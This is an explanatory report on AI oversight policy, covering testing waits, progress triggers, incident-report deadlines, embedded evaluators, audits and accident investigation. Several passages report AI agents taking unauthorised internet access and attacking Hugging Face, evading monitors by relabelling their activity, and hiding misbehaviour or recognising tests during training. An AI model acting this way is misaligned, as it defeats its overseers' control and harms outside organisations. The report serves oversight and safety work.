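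A speed limit on AI improvement is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building better ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes such a limit as one of five elements of future legislation. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The newspaper saw the difference between this recommendation and Anthropic's own wait as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals. Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait over time.

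Häggström found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project and calculated an even shorter delay. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

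These results matter most to people who want to slow AI down. For oversight, it matters more whether testers can finish before the company starts relying on a model. Fourteen calendar days contain ten business days, half the EU's figure, while 60 days contain about 43, more than double it. A 60-day wait could therefore help testers a lot even if it barely changed when superintelligence arrives.

Anthropic also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company counted the issues itself, and the total doesn't show how many were serious. Still, unlike a longer queue for the same few testers, a delay that frees people for safety work adds to oversight capacity.

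Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* suggests a simpler rule under which companies would use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Outsiders would then always have access to the models that were speeding up AI research. Brinton calculates from METR's data that, from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on an index of capabilities. The rule would be easier to check than a waiting period. But it would need a minimum testing period alongside it, because companies would have a new reason to hurry a release if their researchers could not use a model until the public had it.

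### Tests triggered by progress

A fixed minimum testing period is the same length for a small advance as for a large one. Automatic triggers address a sudden rise in the need for oversight by requiring more checks when a model becomes more capable, when it gains new tools, or after a certain amount of time.

A developer can test the exact model it is about to use, or test an earlier version and leave a safety margin. If the earlier version is far enough below the danger level, the next one is unlikely to be above it. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, took the second approach. It required new tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods).

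Suppose a company has to repeat its tests whenever it uses four times as much computing power, with no adjustment for efficiency. If it trains its next model with three times as much, using methods that are twice as efficient, the effect is like a sixfold increase, yet no test is due. A time limit provides some protection because the company has to test the model after three months even if no other measure has triggered a test.

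The EU's code lets developers choose their own trigger points, which they must describe and justify. Samwald and colleagues give training compute, elapsed time, stages of development and access to new tools as examples. At each point, the developer runs lighter tests, such as automated ones. These tests do not have to meet the standard that includes the 20 days, but worrying results should lead to a deeper assessment.

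A developer must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and another if something seriously undermines the original case for its safety, such as an accident or near miss involving a similar model, or new evidence that the earlier tests were misleading. If the developer deliberately changes a model already on sale, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. The most capable models need an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

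Triggers during development would address a complaint from one of the main outside testers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier. A near-miss trigger might have helped, because a review of the unauthorised internet access in late May could have alerted people outside the team that noticed it.

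Developers who sign the code also have to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk. A company that expects to reach it in the spring can hire and train testers over the winter. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not prepare in this way for the bank's growth.

Monitoring can also expand automatically. OpenAI's monitoring rule for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, covers each stronger model without a new decision. But someone still has to judge whether an unfinished research model is as capable as Sol, and the people who know the model best may be the ones who want to run it.

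A trigger is also of limited use unless someone has decided what happens next. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists promises to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI made such a promise before writing the standard its safeguards had to meet, and *openai has already ended an internal pause* calls OpenAI's condition for resuming work "completely circular". The post urges companies to publish their criteria before they find that a model has crossed the threshold.

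The EU's code partly achieves this. A developer must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. The code controls later updates less tightly, so a developer might still revise its criteria with a particular model in mind, but it would have to record how and why it changed them.

### When the clock starts on an incident report

Reporting deadlines make regulators less dependent on a company's goodwill after an incident. The EU's code sets four deadlines, depending on the type of harm. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also set deadlines for developers of the most advanced models.

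| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
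| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident has occurred |

All these reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows. OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after recognising it, so the EU's five-day limit would have changed little.

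An earlier start would have made a much bigger difference. If the unauthorised internet access that staff noticed around May 26 had counted as a serious breach, a report would have been due about six weeks before the agents first took data from Hugging Face's production systems. But the EU's deadlines cover serious incidents, while near misses mainly feed into the developer's own risk assessments. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, so a break-in that exposed only data might not qualify.

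If a reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can also benefit from not looking for one. The EU's code tries to prevent this by requiring developers to keep track of possible incidents, check media and police reports, and make it easy for outsiders to contact them. Developers must report harm even if they only reasonably suspect that a model caused it. The code's preamble warns that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before anyone recognises an incident. OpenAI's responders accidentally lost evidence this way on July 5, when they rebuilt a software store and erased the agents' messages.

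Very short deadlines can produce hasty reports, since few companies can explain a complicated attack in five days. To avoid this, the EU's code splits reporting into stages. The first report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm and the model involved. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

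These reports go to regulators, but others may need them more. The Australian government would not necessarily have learned of the breach of its Medicare portal any sooner if Brussels had received a prompt report. A duty to notify the victim would address this problem more directly.

Congress could also override the state deadlines with a weaker federal law. Amodei has argued that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz strongly agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and would let Congress override the states only on specific points that federal law already covers.

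### Keeping election safeguards after the vote

Platforms can also agree in advance to keep safeguards on for a set period. In March 2024, the European Commission published election guidelines for very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. The guidelines recommend having safeguards in place one to six months before an election period and keeping them for at least a month after the vote, depending on the risk. They are not binding, but a platform that departs from them must show that its own measures are equally effective.

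A minimum period for keeping safeguards in place addresses their early removal, which was the problem at Facebook in December 2020, but a month would have been too short. Facebook switched off most of its emergency measures between November 30 and December 10. A one-month minimum, ending on December 3, would have kept a couple of them on for a few extra days, and all of them could still have been off weeks before the Capitol riot.

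A better rule for that election would have tied the end of the measures to events. Facebook could have kept them until the losing candidate conceded or the new president took office on January 20, whichever came first. The guidelines allow this because they base the period on the risk, but they rely on the platform to judge that risk, and Facebook misjudged it in December 2020.

### Costs, rivals and small updates

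Fixed rules make everyone wait, including people who need a repair. *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), by two Netflix employees, makes this argument about ordinary software. When a company responds to a failure by freezing all changes, security patches wait too, and the backlog goes out all at once when the freeze ends. The same could happen with AI models if a safer version had to wait as long as a more dangerous one. annawang's emergency exception helps only after an incident has begun, so a developer that wants to replace a flawed model before it does harm would need a lighter procedure for safer versions, like the one in the EU's code.

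The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because a law that makes every American company wait can't bind a Chinese one. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and China does not wait. If Gould and Bostock's estimate is right, a 60-day rule would use up about 70% of that lead (126 of 180 days), and a 14-day rule about 20%. Amodei argues, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as stricter limits on chip exports. That argument is persuasive for a 14-day wait. For 60 days or more, it depends on how large the lead is and whether China could agree to a similar rule.

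Small updates are a better reason for flexibility, since testing a minor change for 20 days could take evaluators away from a model that needs them. But small changes can add up. Five updates that each improve a model by 4% make it about 22% better (1.04^5 = 1.22), though each looks minor compared with the previous version. The EU's code limits this by requiring developers to compare a new model with one that either went through the full assessment or was on the market before the code came out. This makes it harder for a developer to exempt one model and then use it as the baseline for the next.

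A minimum period can also turn into a deadline. If the wait is 20 business days, managers can schedule the launch for the twenty-first, and evaluators who are still repeating a failed test will face the same rush as drug reviewers at the FDA. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by also requiring a finished report from the evaluators before release. That would give the evaluators considerable power to delay a product, so companies would probably want a say in choosing them.

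## Embedded evaluators, external auditors and independent investigators

A minimum testing period gives evaluators time, but someone still has to choose them and decide what they can see. Outsiders are in a weak position if they have to negotiate this in the week of a launch or just after an accident. Some industries avoid the problem by keeping overseers on site permanently. The United States stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and keeps examiners at its largest banks year-round, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

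AI companies began trying something similar in 2026 with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. The companies have also promised to hire external auditors, who check whether an organisation meets a standard. Aviation has a third kind of institution, a permanent public body that investigates accidents.

### What evaluators can find from the inside

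In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. These systems covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could avoid monitoring by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that the systems missed some agents working for other agents, a bug Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

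Someone testing only the finished model could not have found either problem, because the flaws were in the software around it. OpenAI has also worked with METR to stress-test its own monitors, according to Mowshowitz.

The March assessment and the six-day Hugging Face investigation were both short, one-off projects. Charnock and colleagues warn that if companies arrange each review separately, they may be more willing to arrange one when they expect good results. With a permanent team, companies would no longer choose whether each review happens.

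### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Anthropic could remove commercially sensitive, legally privileged or security-related information and other parties' secrets from the team's reports, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

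On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Within ten days, OpenAI had published its own principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under one of them, the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it needs a time limit, or a company could use it to postpone bad news.

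### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings.

| Assessor | What it will assess | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
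| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own software for analysing models' internal activity |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |

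Apollo's project is the largest whose size is public. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for undermining their safeguards.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

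Training records matter because a model can behave badly halfway through training and then learn to hide it. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. An evaluator who received only the finished model would see the higher figure but not the rise, and could not look for its cause.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Mowshowitz reports that it has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to retest the company's monitors.

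### What the assessors can publish

Apollo will write two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns from talking to employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could report this after finding the gap in the records. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation, although it could report that OpenAI had refused to give it.

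Transluce set out the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether they get any extra access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

This last restriction is serious because a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report, though the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see it in the full findings it receives. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

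### Whether the agreements keep Altman's promise

The agreements do not give the assessors the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

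An employee with a serious concern may not be on the list, so it could keep assessors from the people they most need to hear from. Before the Hugging Face attack, an assessor who could talk freely to staff or read their messages might have connected the warning signs that separate groups had noticed.

Goodfire's role also differs from the others' because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, though still useful. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

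OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, the company's head of frontier assurances, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The agreements still give outsiders much more access than they had before. Apollo had three days with Astra before its release and will now have four months to examine how OpenAI trains and uses its models. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

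However, these projects are temporary. Transluce's six-week project runs from early December to January, and Apollo's four-month project will be over by the spring. If OpenAI has a serious incident next summer, it may have to negotiate access again. Those negotiations will be shorter because of the pilots, since the two sides will already have contracts to copy and people who know the systems.

### What Anthropic has done since its pledge

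The main outside assessment at Anthropic since the pledge was already under way when the pledge was made. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did about 27 person-weeks of work, nine times as much as in the March pilot. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

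*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. If the central estimate is right, a review every six months now has to cover as much progress as an annual review once did. This is a good argument for keeping evaluators on site.

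METR also disagreed in public with Anthropic, which had published a report in August on the risks of automating its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Readers cannot check much of the evidence, though. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

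Amodei's pledge might not have prevented this, because it lets Anthropic remove commercially sensitive information. A ban on hiding unfavourable findings protects an evaluator's conclusions, but readers may still have to take them on trust. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic had hosted a much longer review than before, but the reviewers were there for a project on one question and were not the permanent team Amodei had described.

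### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, often called the White House Accord. Each company committed to adopting controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, giving an internal team enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, bringing in outside assessors, and having an independent board committee review its progress.

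Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

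The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
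| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Companies are also due to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are ready. An auditor could use that month to improve the standards. But if each company writes its own standards, a clean audit may show only that the company met a low standard.

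Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI has presented its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If those agreements count as its external audit, the December deadline may change little at OpenAI, though it could make more difference at companies that have had less outside scrutiny.

A law requiring annual audits would give auditors a firmer position, because a company could not skip the audit in a year when it expected a bad result. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it.

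### How the United States investigates transport accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. Congress funds the board and made it independent of the Department of Transportation, so it can criticise the department's regulators as well as airlines and manufacturers.

Specialists at the US National Transportation Safety Board take turns on call for a "go team", which can leave for a major accident at short notice. Depending on the accident, the team may include experts on engines, aircraft structures, weather and human performance. Because the board already employs them, it does not have to recruit investigators or agree their terms while evidence is disappearing.

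The board's investigators can enter an accident site, examine wreckage and inspect records. The board can also order people to testify or hand over documents, and courts can enforce its orders. OpenAI's investigators had no such power, and OpenAI excluded its own decisions from their investigation.

Those decisions may have mattered. In September, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball's summary adds that executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. This makes it more likely that time pressure contributed to the attack, although a few emails can't show how much. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the rest of the emails.

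The NTSB also needs help from the companies it investigates, because nobody knows an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. Under its party system, it invites manufacturers, airlines, unions and others with useful technical knowledge to take part, but not lawyers or insurers. The parties' experts join fact-gathering groups led by NTSB staff. The parties may suggest conclusions, but the board determines the probable cause.

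A manufacturer that breaks the rules of an investigation can lose access to its findings. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing joined the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation as a party, but in June it gave reporters details that the board had not released, so the board stopped sharing investigative information with the company.

A weakness of the party system is that a manufacturer's engineers have a reason to direct attention away from their employer, which may face lawsuits over the accident. The board can reduce this risk by checking their work, but it needs enough experts of its own to do so.

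Legal powers also can't recover missing evidence. Boeing could not find records of the work on the panel, and it had recorded over the factory security video. A major investigation often takes a year or two, which is a long time in AI, where companies release new models every few months. The board can publish preliminary facts and urgent recommendations much sooner, but it cannot ground an aircraft or order a repair, so it has to persuade regulators and companies to act.

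Even a permanent, publicly funded institution can be absent at a critical moment. During the government shutdown of 2018–19, the board had to furlough most of its staff, and investigators could not travel to many accidents. But a federal budget dispute is unlikely to depend on how an accident would make one manufacturer look.

### Who has control

The three arrangements differ most in what a company can do when it dislikes where an inquiry is heading:

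| | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Auditors under the accord | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI provides computing and equipment, and Transluce takes no fee | The companies | Congress |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | The companies and their auditors, within broad commitments | The board |
| Who can end access | OpenAI, by not renewing an agreement | The companies, because the accord is voluntary | Congress, by changing the law or cutting funds |
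| Who controls publication | The assessors, subject to redactions | The companies and their auditors, with no deadline for finishing | The board |

The NTSB is the strongest of the three once an accident has happened, but it mainly investigates and doesn't watch factories every day. Embedded evaluators may find a weakness before anyone gets hurt. AI companies would benefit from both embedded evaluators and independent investigators, and the investigators could start faster if evaluators already on site knew where the records were.

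### Capture, secrets and too few assessors

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may become too sympathetic to it, a problem known as capture. They may make friends there, hope for jobs or want the company to invite them back. Refusing payment, as METR and Transluce have done, removes only one source of pressure. Apollo Research's usual policy is to charge market rates but refuse any fee that depends on the result (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It also bars staff from assessing companies in which they have a financial interest.

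Charnock and colleagues suggest moving evaluators between companies and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. They also recommend a waiting period before an evaluator can join a developer they have assessed. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year. These rules would leave evaluators knowing less about each company's systems and might deter recruits.

Companies may also look for the most lenient evaluator. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. Evaluators would then have less reason to fear losing work over a harsh report, because they would no longer need the company to choose them again.

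Independent evaluators can still fail if nobody acts on their findings. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about its main weaknesses at least nine months before it collapsed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend sending serious findings to a named senior employee, then to the board if the response is inadequate and, in exceptional cases, to the government.

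Developers have reason to worry about confidentiality, because evaluators working on site can learn valuable secrets by accident. Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by using company laptops and leaving their notes on site. Their reports can also become evidence in court. For example, a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for scrutiny may therefore take on legal risks that a more secretive rival avoids, which is a good reason to make scrutiny compulsory for all developers.

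Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that learns exactly what is in a test can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines ways to protect both sides' secrets with cryptography or special hardware. This protection matters more for embedded evaluators than for remote ones, because embedded evaluators often run their tests on the developer's computers.

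The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. If each of the accord's six signatories hosted a team the size of Apollo's all year, they would need 36 evaluators in total. That number would rise to 72 if evaluators spent every second year away from the companies to stay independent. Charnock and colleagues expect some of these people to come from the organisations that test models before release, so better oversight inside companies could at first reduce pre-release testing.

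Standard contracts and shared methods would save evaluators some time. Evaluators can also examine several companies in one exercise, as METR did with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This approach requires far fewer people than a permanent team at each company, but it leaves gaps between reviews. Each company also approved which of its secrets METR could publish.
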